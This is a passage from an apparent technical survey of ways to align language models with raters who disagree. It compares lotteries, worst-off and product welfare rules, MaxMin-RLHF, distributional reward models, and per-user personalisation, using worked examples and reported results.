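To meet the guarantee, the rule gives everyone Model 2 a third of the time, even though both groups prefer Model 1 to Model 2 by 80% to 20%. Model 2 is included only because it does well against Model 3 among Spanish speakers. Including Model 2 makes sense if users might switch to Model 3, but it is a poor way to please them if nobody offers them that model.

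Khalaf and colleagues also used 37,109 votes on 23 models, cast on the LMArena leaderboard (formerly Chatbot Arena) from April to July 2025. They grouped the votes by the language of the prompt, which was English, Polish, Russian or Chinese. The ordinary maximal lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery with ρ = 1 divided the probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4.

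Some of the apparent disagreement between languages could be chance. Khalaf and colleagues highlight the five pairs of models, out of 253, on which the groups disagreed most. The pair with the most disagreement had only 5 Chinese, 17 Polish and 10 Russian votes. Their second test is more convincing, because they computed each lottery from 80% of the votes and tested it on the rest. Increasing ρ raised the win rate in the worst-served language and modestly lowered it in the best-served ones. The gap between training and test win rates also shrank, from about 6 percentage points to 2. They found a similar trade-off on HUMAINE, another set of votes on language models, with raters grouped by ethnicity.

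They offer a formula for choosing ρ when the only uncertainty is sampling error in the groups' shares:

ρ = √(K/n) + √((2/n) · log(2/δ)),

where K is the number of groups, n the number of raters in the sample and δ the accepted chance of failure. With 4 groups, 37,109 independent votes and δ = 0.05, this gives about 0.025. A developer who sets ρ near 1 is therefore mainly deciding to protect small groups. The formula also treats each group's margins as known exactly, which five votes can't justify.

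### Drawing a random rater's favourite

A simpler lottery draws one rater at random and outputs that rater's favourite. In the 40/35/25 example, it chooses A, B and C with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. In the 55/45 example, it chooses A with a probability of 55% and B with 45%. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest that a language model may do something like this before any training on preferences, since it imitates the people who wrote its training text, and those who wrote more have more influence.

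Under random-rater choice, nobody can gain by lying about their favourite, because a rater's answer matters only if the system draws that rater, and it then decides the output. Maximal lotteries lack this property. Suppose a fifth of the raters who report C, A, B in the 40/35/25 example (5% of all raters) really rank A last. If they said so, the majority for A over B would fall from 65% to 60%, and the lottery would become A 56%, B 22% and C 22%. By pretending to prefer A to B, they reduce A's probability from 56% to 50% and raise the probability of C, their favourite, from 22% to 30%. A can benefit from losing support because each response's probability depends on the margin between the other two.

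Random-rater choice also avoids vote splitting, because several wordings of the blunt criticism would together still have a 55% chance.

The main weakness of choosing a random rater's favourite is that it ignores compromises. In the earlier example of three groups with different favourite jokes and a mild joke that everyone ranks second, this rule never outputs the mild joke, while the maximal lottery always does. If a response is the favourite of 1% of raters and everyone else finds it appalling, this rule still has a 1% chance of choosing it. The maximal lottery never chooses it if some other response beats all the rest by majority.

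### Objections to randomising

One objection is that people who ask the same question get different answers. This hardly matters for comments on a poem, since language models usually sample their responses anyway. Halpern and colleagues point out that sampling from several policies also keeps outputs varied over repeated use, which can be valuable in creative work. The objection is much stronger when the answer affects what people receive. If 20% of customers want a college-admissions assistant to mention the Pell Grant, an assistant that follows a randomly chosen rater would mention it to only one low-income student in five, which would be hard to justify to the others. The developer could instead make a single random draw and use the result for everyone, but then the same people would be disappointed every time.

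The drawn response may also suit nobody in the conversation, because the lottery's probabilities come from the whole population of raters. A maximal lottery never outputs a response that every rater ranks below the same alternative, but a user may still dislike the response it draws. The next table shows how often a random rater would get each of their choices in the 40/35/25 example.

| Rule | Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
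|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| Always B | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| Maximal lottery | 34.5% | 31% | 34.5% |
| Random rater's favourite | 34.5% | 32.75% | 32.75% |

Always choosing B gives more raters their favourite and fewer their last choice than either lottery does. If a favourite is worth about the same to every rater, and so are a second choice and a last choice, B is the better output for one unknown user. A defender of lotteries can reply that these ranks depend on which other responses are listed, while 65% of raters prefer A to B whatever the list. That is a good reason for a group to reject B as its collective choice, but a weaker reason to make one user more likely to get a last choice.

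Koriyama and Liang raise a related concern, that Nash learning is pessimistic because it optimises against an adversary who picks the response that does best against the lottery. No such adversary exists, though it does represent real uncertainty about which alternatives users will have in mind. A developer who knows the likely alternatives can instead maximise the average win rate against them.

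A lottery also depends on reliable margins. With one randomly chosen rater per pair, the 55/45 example produces a cycle 25% of the time. The lottery then gives each response a probability of one third, even C, which every rater ranks below B. A larger panel makes such a cycle much less likely.

Maximal lotteries handle copies better than the Borda rule. Adding more padded responses like C to the 55/45 example never displaces A, and exact copies of a response just split its probability. Khalaf and colleagues prove that adding inferior versions of a model doesn't change the weight on the other models. But Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates can still change the lottery, however close they are to the original. Suppose B beats A by 50.1% to 49.9%, and a slightly better wording of A beats both of them by the same margin. Adding the new wording switches the lottery from always choosing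 B to always choosing the new wording. This can be defended as majority rule, but it means trivial edits can change the output when raters are almost evenly split.

That all-or-nothing behaviour is the most serious problem for contested prompts. A response that 51% of raters prefer to every alternative gets all the probability, just as it would if 99% did. In the 55/45 example, the maximal lottery always chooses A, which the 45% rank last, even if the majority likes B almost as much.

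The base-model penalty softens this, but the minority's share then depends on the base model's outputs and on τ. A developer could also require a minimum probability for B, since the linear program can include such constraints. Khalaf and colleagues use a constraint to keep a lottery's running costs within a budget. Someone would have to choose the minimum, and the majority could fairly ask why it should be 30% rather than 10%.

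## Protecting the raters who would be worst served

A system can also protect a minority without randomising, by using a rule that returns one response but gives bad outcomes more weight than good ones. The simplest rule of this kind looks only at the group that each response serves worst:

ŷ = argmax over y of min over g of u_g(y),

where u_g(y) is the average utility of response y in group g. Economists call this the egalitarian or maximin rule, and often associate it with the philosopher John Rawls.

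This rule picks B under both of the earlier utility tables for the 55/45 example. Each entry below is a response's utility for the group it serves worst.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First table | 0 (minority) | 0.9 (majority) | 0 (majority) |
| Second table | 0.1 (minority) | 0.2 (majority) | 0 (majority) |

Maximising average utility also selects B in the first table, but it selects A in the second, where the averages are 0.595 for A and 0.245 for B. Choosing B in the second table lowers each majority member's utility by 0.8 and raises each minority member's by only 0.2. The maximin rule still selects B because the lowest utility rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and it would do so even if the minority were 1% of the raters.

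To apply the rule, we need to know which group is worse off, but not how the size of one group's gain compares with another's loss. In the Pell Grant example, suppose low-income students are worse off than other customers whichever answer they get. The rule then selects the answer that mentions the grant if that helps these students at all, and no one has to estimate how much.

### The product of utilities

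A less extreme rule multiplies everyone's utilities together and picks the response with the largest product, which economists call Nash welfare. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) places the product between the average and the worst-off rule, in one family of generalised means:

M_p(y) = (Σ_g w_g · u_g(y)^p)^(1/p),

where w_g is group g's share of the raters. With p = 1 this is average utility. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks responses in the same order as the product, and as p approaches −∞ it becomes the utility of the worst-off group. The second utility table gives the following results.

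| p | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.595 | 0.245 | A |
| 0 (product) | 0.355 | 0.240 | A |
| −1 | 0.198 | 0.235 | B |
| −∞ (worst-off) | 0.100 | 0.200 | B |

The chosen output changes at a p of about −0.64, and a developer cannot determine from the ratings whether p should be above or below that value. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) explicitly separates the statistical task of estimating each party's preferences from the normative task of choosing how to combine them.

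A clear advantage of the product over average utility is that multiplying all of one group's utilities by ten doesn't change the choice, because every response's product grows by the same factor. *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (2026) points out that people therefore can't gain influence by reporting larger numbers, though they can when the rule adds utilities.

But the product depends heavily on where zero falls on each person's scale. In the second table, the minority could switch the choice from A to B by reporting a utility for A below about 0.04 instead of 0.1. If the developer scales each person's utilities from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best, every rater can veto their last choice, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. That leaves only B in the poem example. With hundreds of raters and a short list, every response might be somebody's last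 choice, and all the products would be zero.

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) applied such rules to language models before the methods described below. Its reward model predicts how likely each person is to agree with a draft statement, given that person's opinion. The system then uses these predictions to look for the statement with the highest group welfare. The main results use average utility, and the worst-off and product rules appear in an appendix. All three versions assume that one person's predicted agreement is comparable with another's.

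### Training for the worst-off group

Group-wise worst-case training for RLHF goes back to *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024). Its objective is

π* = argmax over π of min over g of E[r_g(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base),

where r_g is a separate reward model for group g. Datasets seldom record which group a rater belongs to, so the method has to find the groups itself:

1. The developer chooses a number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
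2. Each rater joins the group whose reward model makes that rater's recorded choices most probable.
3. Each reward model learns again from the raters now in its group. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the groups settle.
4. Training finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and takes a reinforcement learning step toward that group's reward. This step then repeats.

Chakraborty and colleagues also measured how badly a single reward model can serve a minority. They had GPT-4 simulate two groups of raters with different preferences and varied each group's share of the training data.

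| Ratio in training | Accuracy on the larger group | Accuracy on the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the ratio between the two groups is 10:1, the reward model predicts the smaller group's choices less accurately than chance. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) attributes the neglect of minorities to averaging in the training objective, and argues that corrections after deployment address only the symptoms.

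With MaxMin training, the smaller group preferred the new policy's responses to the base model's 60.0%, 56.0% and 55.6% of the time on three datasets. With a single reward model trained on a 10:1 ratio of larger-group to smaller-group raters, it did so 45.1%, 46.0% and 45.0% of the time. The larger group did about equally well either way. However, the MaxMin reward models seem to have learned from equal numbers of raters in each group, so the fairest comparison is with a single reward model trained at 1:1. MaxMin's advantage for the smaller group is then about 8, 2 and 3 percentage points. Each figure comes from only 50 prompts judged by GPT-4, so gaps of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance.

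In another test, 80% of simulated raters wanted film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced long, positive text, while MaxMin training produced short, positive text. This is encouraging, but a review can easily satisfy both groups, which comments on a poem couldn't do if some raters wanted them harsh and others wanted them gentle.

Step 4 has a more basic problem, because the arbitrary constant in each group's rewards can determine which group has the lowest average. Developers need to set a common starting point, for example by giving the base model's responses an average reward of zero in every group. The rule then maximises the smallest improvement over the base model in any group. That is a sensible goal, but it doesn't account for whether the base model already served some groups better than others. The rule still requires a gain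 of 1 to mean the same in each group.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to DPO, which needs no separate reward model. The method gives each group a weight and raises it as that group's training loss accumulates. It also scales up the updates for small groups, so they don't lose influence merely because their comparisons come up less often. Ramesh and colleagues report large improvements for the worst-served groups on survey data about global opinions. However, the prompt includes the group's identity, so the policy can learn to answer each group differently, which is easier than finding one response for all groups.

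A high loss also doesn't necessarily mean that a group is badly served. If one group's raters answer at random, the average loss on their comparisons can't fall below 0.69. A group with firm preferences might have a loss of 0.40 that further training could halve. A method that minimises the highest loss would keep trying to reduce the loss on the random answers, so developers should remove them first.

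### Reward models that predict a distribution

Group methods need either a record of each rater's group or enough judgements from each rater to infer it. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose in two forms, needs neither. The reward model gives each response a distribution of scores, and its width is meant to show how much the score depends on hidden context, such as who is judging.

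The mean-and-variance form gives each response y a normal distribution with mean μ(y) and standard deviation s(y). If the scores of two responses are independent draws, their difference is also normal, with mean μ(y⁺) − μ(y⁻) and variance s(y⁺)² + s(y⁻)². The loss for a comparison in which a rater preferred y⁺ is minus the log of the probability that this difference is positive:

−log Φ( (μ(y⁺) − μ(y⁻)) / √(s(y⁺)² + s(y⁻)²) ),

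where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The categorical form uses a fixed list of evenly spaced scores v₁ < v₂ < … < vₙ and learns a probability pᵢ(y) for each. Its loss is

−log Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(y⁺) · pⱼ(y⁻) · t(i, j),

where t(i, j) is 1 if vᵢ is above vⱼ, 1/2 if they are equal and 0 if vᵢ is below vⱼ.

The categorical form can match the poem example exactly, which no set of Bradley–Terry scores can do. Suppose the possible scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Response A gets a 4 with probability 0.55 and a 1 with probability 0.45, while B always gets a 3 and C always gets a 2. A then beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B always beats C. The mean-and-variance form can approach these win rates by making A's variance ever larger, but it can't match them exactly, because a normal distribution has one peak and A's scores have two.

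We can't determine from these scores which response has the higher average utility. On the four-point scale, B's mean is 3 and A's is 2.65. On a five-point scale, A could get a 5 or a 1, B a 3 and C a 2, which fits the comparisons equally well but gives A the higher mean, at 3.2. Quantiles depend only on the order of the scores, so they rank the responses the same way in both fits. Any quantile below 0.45 puts B first, which protects the minority, and any quantile above 0.45, including the median, puts A first, as the majority prefers.

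### Measuring hidden disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise a whole dataset with

r² = Var[μ(y)] / (Var[μ(y)] + E[s(y)²]),

where the variance and the average run over responses. The numerator measures how much the responses' mean scores differ. The second term in the denominator is the average spread of scores for a single response. An r² of 1 means that the response alone determines the score, and lower values mean that hidden context matters more. In the four-point fit to the poem example, r² is about 0.19, because A's divided scores outweigh the differences between the three means.

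A 2023 test of the measure used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset. Raters had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. With the mean-and-variance form, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and 0.53 for the two combined without labels. The categorical form gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, respectively.

Both forms detected the mixture, but developers should compare r² values only within one form, because a value of 0.53 came from mixed data under one and from single-objective data under the other. A low r² also doesn't show whether raters held conflicting values or were careless, since both widen the distribution. Developers would still need to repeat questions to tell the two apart.

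The same study tried low quantiles as a safeguard. Each test pair contained a safe and an unsafe response, and the researchers counted how often a reward model preferred the unsafe one. They also measured how often it agreed with raters about which of two ordinary responses was more helpful. All the models in the table were trained on the combined data.

| Reward model | Preferred the unsafe response | Helpfulness accuracy |
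|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by 0.01-quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 0.01-quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came entirely from ranking responses by a low quantile of the predicted distribution. When responses were ranked by the mean, both new models did worse than the standard one. The quantile helped because a response that scores high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness has a wide distribution, so its score at a low quantile is poor. The disagreement in this study came from two sets of instructions that each covered half of the data. A minority of 5% would affect the comparisons much less, and the study doesn't test whether the model would detect it.

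### Newer distributional and risk-averse methods

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, try to remove restrictions on the distribution's shape. They point out that the mean-and-variance form can't represent two peaks, and that the categorical form's precision is limited by the width of its steps. A third approach predicts a set of quantiles, but these can cross, putting the 20% quantile below the 10% one. The diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into a score over several stages, guided by the response. Repeating this many times gives a sample of scores, from which a developer can calculate a mean, variance or quantile.

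Wang and colleagues report that the predicted distributions have more distinct peaks for responses that human raters disagreed about more. This is better evidence than a benchmark score because it checks the distributions against repeated human judgements. But when the data contain only comparisons, they have to invent the scores, giving the preferred response a target of 0.5 and the rejected response a target of −0.5. A Bradley–Terry term in the loss helps to keep the two in order. In the poem example, B loses 27.5% of its comparisons if raters judge all pairs equally often, so its targets also have two peaks, even though nobody ranks it last. All three responses have some targets at −0.5, and a 0.01-quantile of the targets couldn't separate them. The model therefore needs real ratings before its lower quantiles can identify the responses that some raters would hate.

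*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) chooses among finished candidates without retraining anything. It ranks them by

V(y) = −(1/λ) · log E[exp(−λ · R(y))],

where R(y) is the rating that a random rater would give and λ sets the aversion to risk. When λ is close to 0, this is the average rating. As λ grows, it approaches the lowest rating that anyone gives. If we use the second utility table as ratings, the choice moves from A to B when λ passes about 5.7.

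One variant considers only the candidates whose value is close to the best and outputs the one with the least disagreement. In a human evaluation, its average score was 8.08, compared with 7.56 for choosing the candidate with the highest estimated mean. On the 20% of prompts with the most disagreement, it raised the average from 7.62 to 8.34 and reduced the spread between raters from 1.00 to 0.65.

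No rule can achieve a higher average rating than one that always picks the response with the highest true average. The gain in average rating must therefore come largely from avoiding candidates whose scores were overestimated, not from a trade between satisfied and dissatisfied raters. Zou and colleagues show that penalizing spread makes sense when only a few ratings are available, because the mean of a controversial response is harder to estimate.

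Developers need to distinguish caution about uncertain reward estimates from caution about disagreement between raters. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a best-of-n rule that uses the lower end of a confidence interval for each reward. More data would narrow the intervals until the rule picked the output with the highest reward, but the raters could still disagree.

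### Worst cases over an ambiguous state

Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, compare an expected-utility rule with a worst-case rule on two tasks where experts often disagree: writing reviews of research papers to support human reviewers, and replying to a student who has made a mistake. In both tasks, the best text depends on a state ω that has no single correct value. For a review, ω is the score the paper deserves, and for a reply it is the teaching strategy. The expected-utility rule is the Bayes decision rule with loss −u(y, ω), where u(y, ω) measures how good the text y is and how well it fits that score or strategy. A model supplies the probability p(ω | x) of each state.

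The worst-case rule considers only plausible states, which a method called conformal prediction selects. The developer takes held-out examples with known labels and computes 1 − p(ω | x) for each label. The next step is to find a threshold that at least 95% of these values don't exceed. For a new prompt, the set C(x) contains every state whose value is within the threshold, and it will include the true label at least 95% of the time if the new data resemble the old. The worst-case rule is then

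ŷ = argmax over y of min over ω in C(x) of u(y, ω).

The guarantee assumes that each example has one true label. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 55% of people want bluntness and 45% dislike harshness. The values are 0.45 for "wants bluntness" and 0.55 for "dislikes harshness". If the developer calibrates on majority labels, every label is "wants bluntness", so the threshold is 0.45 and the set leaves out the minority. If the developer calibrates on individual raters' labels, 45% of the values are 0.55, so the threshold rises to 0.55 and the set includes both groups. With either utility table, the worst-case rule picks A after calibration on majority labels and B after calibration on individual labels.

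Daheim and Gurevych use individual labels where several are available, following Monte Carlo conformal prediction. This weakens the theoretical guarantee from 95% to 90%, although coverage often stays near 95% in practice. Coverage is also an average over prompts and labels, so if a group supplies 5% of the labels, its labels could be missing from every set without violating a 95% guarantee.

For each task, a language model wrote 64 reviews or 32 replies, a second model judged their utility, and a third scored the winner. The table shows how actionable the reviews were, on a scale from 1 to 4. The first number in each pair is for submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and the second is for NLPEER, a collection of peer-reviewed papers.

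| Rule | Gemma 3 | Mistral 3 | Qwen3 | Tutoring reward | Tutoring win rate over a random candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 1.99 / 1.89 | 1.92 / 1.79 | 1.59 / 1.48 | 0.858 | – |
| Expected utility | 2.13 / 2.15 | 2.26 / 2.18 | 1.69 / 1.55 | 0.892 | 54.3% |
| Expected utility within the conformal set | 2.14 / 2.13 | 2.26 / 2.14 | 1.68 / 1.53 | 0.892 | 54.3% |
| Worst case within the conformal set | 2.04 / 1.93 | 2.13 / 1.93 | 1.67 / 1.35 | 0.809 | 39.3% |

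Expected utility improved on a random candidate every time. The worst-case rule helped less with reviews, although with Qwen3 it did best on a few criteria, such as whether readers could verify the claims. In tutoring it did worse than choosing at random. Some of the benefit of expected utility probably comes from having a judge choose among many candidates, but the experiments can't show how much because they include no rule that uses the judge but ignores the state. Predicting review scores more accurately made no significant difference to the quality of the reviews.

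The worst-case rule failed in tutoring because the conformal sets were too wide, containing 77% of the possible strategies on average. More than half of the sets included the two weak strategies of giving a generic reply and telling the student the solution. Even the best text has low utility under these strategies, so they usually determined the minimum.

Suppose a probing question has a utility of 5 if probing is the right strategy and 1.5 if being generic is, while a bland reply has utilities of 2.5 and 2 in the same two cases. The worst-case rule picks the bland reply because its lowest utility is 2, compared with 1.5 for the question. If probing is right with probability 0.8, the question has an expected utility of 4.3 and the bland reply 2.4. In a test on reviews, generating more candidates improved the results of expected utility but seemed to worsen those of the worst-case rule. Borda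 can also favour bland responses, but it does so because many raters find them acceptable, whereas the worst-case rule chose the bland reply here because of a strategy that few teachers would recommend.

This is a good reason to be careful about which cases go into the minimum, but a weaker reason to reject the worst-off rule for raters. The 45% who rank A last would actually receive it, whereas no student is harmed if the reply is a poor example of a generic reply.

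### Whether one extreme group can dictate the result

Even when every group consists of real people, a very small one can determine which response a worst-off rule picks. Suppose that 1% of raters object to any comment on a poem and value A, B and C at 0, while the other 99% have the utilities in the first table. We add a response D that only thanks the user for sharing the poem, and everyone values it at 0.05. The worst-off rule picks D because every other response leaves somebody at 0. D's average utility is 0.05, compared with 0.94 for B.

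Giving the small group less weight doesn't solve this. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies how to divide a limited amount of feedback among people, using welfare measures that range from average welfare to the welfare of the worst-off. It proves that weights can prioritize chosen subgroups when the measure is an average. For measures near the worst-off end of the range, the weighted and unweighted versions select the same allocation.

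The product rule is more resistant to vetoes than the worst-off rule, as long as nobody's utility is exactly 0. If the 1% value B at 0.01, the worst-off rule still picks D, but the product rule picks B, which has a geometric mean of 0.90 compared with 0.05 for D. Replacing every zero with a small positive number would therefore prevent most vetoes.

Quantiles also limit the power of small groups. The 5% quantile is the utility that only the worst-served 5% of raters fall below. It is 0.9 for B and 0.05 for D, so ranking by it picks B. The drawback is a sharp cut-off, because the rule can completely ignore a group smaller than 5%. Suppose that low-income students are 4% of a college-admissions assistant's customers. Their utility is 1 if the answer mentions the Pell Grant and 0 if it doesn't, while everyone else's is 0.9 with the mention and 1 without it. The 5% quantile is then 0.9 with the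 mention and 1 without it, so the rule leaves the grant out.

Averaging the utility of the worst-served 5%, instead of taking the value at the cut-off, avoids this. If the assistant doesn't mention the grant, that average is 0.2, because the students make up four fifths of the worst-served. Mentioning it raises the average to 0.9, so the assistant does. In the poem example, the worst-served 5% average 0.72 with B and 0.05 with D, so B wins. This seems the best of these rules for a response that everyone must share, provided the utilities are comparable. The 1% and the students both count, but neither group can decide the result unless its loss is large compared with what others stand to lose.

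Developers who work with groups can set a minimum size instead, and apply the worst-off rule only to groups that reach it. This also reduces the effect of sampling error. Suppose 20 groups of 25 raters all have a true average utility of 0.5, and individual utilities have a standard deviation of 0.3. The lowest of the 20 estimated averages will typically be about 0.39, so one group will look badly served by chance, and training would then favour it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general trade-off between overall averages, which can hide real differences between subgroups, and very fine divisions, which add sampling error and encourage unsupported assumptions about the people in each group.

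MaxMin-RLHF has an unstated floor of this kind, because a developer who asks for two groups will get two, and a distinctive 1% of raters will be absorbed into one of them. Someone also has to decide how to divide the raters. Poets and beginners might each be numerous enough to count as groups, while beginners writing in a second language might not be, even if blunt criticism hurts them most.

A developer can also protect the worst-served group less strictly. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst group may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they also try a compromise with the ordinary objective. *Projection Optimization* (2025) lets developers set target levels for each objective, and includes MaxMin-RLHF as a limiting case. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) shows how much the strength of protection can matter,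 although its method guards against changes in the data rather than neglect of a group. Its reward model's average accuracy on a standard benchmark was 72.3% with ordinary training and 72.9% with a robustness setting of 0.2, but fell to 61.0% at 0.4 and 46.4% at the maximum of 1.

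## Choosing per user or offering several responses

The rules so far choose one output, or one lottery over outputs, for everyone. But comments on a poem go to one person, so if that user's preference is known, the system can give A to the 55% who want bluntness and B to the 45% who dislike harshness.

### The highest-reward response for one user

A user-conditioned reward model takes the user h as an additional input, and the system outputs

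ŷ(h) = argmax over y of r(x, y, h).

Choosing per user makes the highest score easy to interpret again, because it marks the response that user is expected to like most. The Bradley–Terry model is also more plausible here, because its noise only has to account for one person's hesitation and mistakes. The Condorcet cycle in the 40/35/25 example no longer matters, because each rater has a clear first choice.

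*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes the benefit of choosing per user as a game. A player picks one of two responses, then scores a point if a randomly drawn user prefers it. Let z(h) be the probability that user h prefers the first response. A player who doesn't know who the user will be can average at most max(E[z], 1 − E[z]). A player who learns this before choosing can average E[max(z, 1 − z)], which is never lower. If everyone in the poem example follows their own preference between A and B 90% of the time, the average rises from 0.54 to 0.90. If all users want the same thing, the average doesn't rise, and the more complicated per-user model may need more training data.

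### Learning a user's preferences from a few comparisons

Training a separate reward model for every user would typically take thousands of comparisons from each. Researchers therefore assume that people judge responses by the same few features and differ in how they weigh them:

r(x, y, h) = Σⱼ wⱼ(h) · φⱼ(x, y),

where φⱼ(x, y) is the amount of feature j in the response and wⱼ(h) is the weight that user h gives it. Two features are enough for the poem. Let A have 1 unit of bluntness, C have 1 unit of padding, and B have neither. A user with weights of 2 for bluntness and −1 for padding ranks the responses A, B, C. A user with weights of −2 and −1 ranks them B, C, A.

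The system can quickly learn which kind of user it has. With these weights, a user who wants bluntness picks A over B 88% of the time, and a user who dislikes harshness does so 12% of the time. If a user picks A once, the probability that they want bluntness rises from 0.55 to 0.90, and a second such choice, on another poem, raises it to 0.985.

In practice nobody supplies the features, so the model has to learn them too:

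1. The developer collects comparisons and records an anonymous identifier for each rater.
2. Training fits the features and every rater's weights together, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.
3. For a new user, the system keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, using a few of that user's comparisons. This is ordinary logistic regression.

Step 2 can get stuck in poor solutions because the features and weights multiply each other. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) avoid this by putting the choices in a table, with one row per rater and one column per pair of responses, and starting training from its singular value decomposition, which finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation. In step 3, they ask the new user about the pair whose outcome is most uncertain under the current weights.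 Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

The comparisons should come from many raters. Barreto and colleagues bound the gap between a model's loss in training and its loss on the whole population. With a fixed number of raters, the bound never reaches zero, however many comparisons each one makes. If the total number of comparisons is fixed, the bound is lowest when each rater makes just one. A developer shouldn't follow that literally, because one comparison can't show which of a person's preferences go together, which the model has to learn. Shenfeld and colleagues also need several raters to judge the same pair. Most available datasets lack this, so the team mostly trained on choices made by language models simulating users.

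### Evidence from simulated and real users

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the method on 28 volunteers, who each compared two answers to 30 prompts. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between the default response of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and a version of it adapted to those weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. That is a substantial gain from 15 choices, especially since the features came from simulated users. Some of the gain could come from changes that nearly everyone likes, and comparing each adapted answer with one adapted to a different volunteer would show how much.

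In a simulation based on PRISM, the method won 76.7% of comparisons against unadapted responses when it had five choices from each user, and 80.2% when it had ten. When the language model instead received the instructions PRISM's participants wrote about how it should behave, it won only 61.9%. People's choices may therefore reveal more than their descriptions of what they want. However, a language model judged these comparisons, and such judges are weak at this task. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that reward models' scores for personalised responses had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, and that the stronger language-model judges did about as well.

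Barreto and colleagues tested whether training requires a record of who made each choice. They created synthetic users who each liked or disliked 13 features of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a new user, their model predicted that user's other choices about 70% of the time. Adapting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to each user did not improve it, apparently because training without rater identifiers had discarded the features on which people differ. A developer who pools the data first can't count on recovering individual preferences afterwards.

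Real users provide less data than is ideal for these methods. *LoRe* (2025) uses 45 comparisons from each simulated user in training and nine from each new one, whereas *One Adapts to Any* (2026) had an average of six conversations per person in PRISM, even after removing the least active people. *PerSPL* (2026) adds the model's own predictions of how each user would judge other responses. This could help if the first predictions are good, but it could also reinforce an early mistake about a user. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) uses a profile of each user's content instead of comparisons, and reports matching the strongest comparison-based method it tested. It measured word overlap with a reference text, though, and a user may not prefer the response with the most overlap.

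### A small set of reward models

If a dataset doesn't record who made each choice, a developer can still train an ensemble of reward models that disagree with one another as often as the raters do. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call such an ensemble pairwise calibrated. Each model has a weight, and for any two responses y and y′, the total weight of the models that score y above y′ should match the share of raters who prefer y. The calibration error is the average squared difference between that weight and that share.

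Two members match the 55/45 example exactly. One has a weight of 0.55 and ranks the responses A, B, C. The other has a weight of 0.45 and ranks them B, C, A. Together they give A 55% against both B and C, and B 100% against C. The developer can then train one policy for each member and use the two policies in several ways:

- The system shows the user a response from each, here A and B.
- The user says which policy suits them, and the system keeps to it.
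- The system draws a policy at random according to the weights. A user then gets their favourite only 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), less than the 55% from always giving A.

The ensemble can stay small however many raters there are. The opinions of k randomly drawn raters have an expected squared error of at most 1/(4k) on any pair, so some ensemble of 25 members has an average squared error of at most 0.01, or about 10 percentage points. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even from exact win rates, so Halpern and colleagues build theirs step by step. They train the first reward model on the vote shares, train each new member on the ensemble's remaining errors, and then readjust the weights.

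On four datasets, two to four ensemble members were enough to beat the best possible single reward model. This result is weaker than it sounds because a single model is scored as if it gave its preferred response 100% of the vote. In the poem example, a single ranking of A, B, C scored this way has an average squared error of 0.135, while the win rates predicted by an ordinary Bradley–Terry model have an error of only 0.03. An ensemble is useful mainly because each member represents a coherent set of preferences that a policy can follow.

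Those points of view may not belong to real people, because very different populations can produce the same win rates, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge. They also prove that a developer can remove members that disagree with the population unusually often and keep most of the calibration. This would exclude a member that reflects abhorrent views, but it might also exclude one that reflects the reasonable views of a small minority.

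### Showing k responses and letting the user pick

A system that knows nothing about the user can write several responses and let the user choose. Cai and Zheng (2026) ask in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* how much this helps in the worst case. They measure the share of users who like at least one of the k responses as much as a rival's single response. A method achieves universal alignment if the share it guarantees against every rival approaches 100% as k grows.

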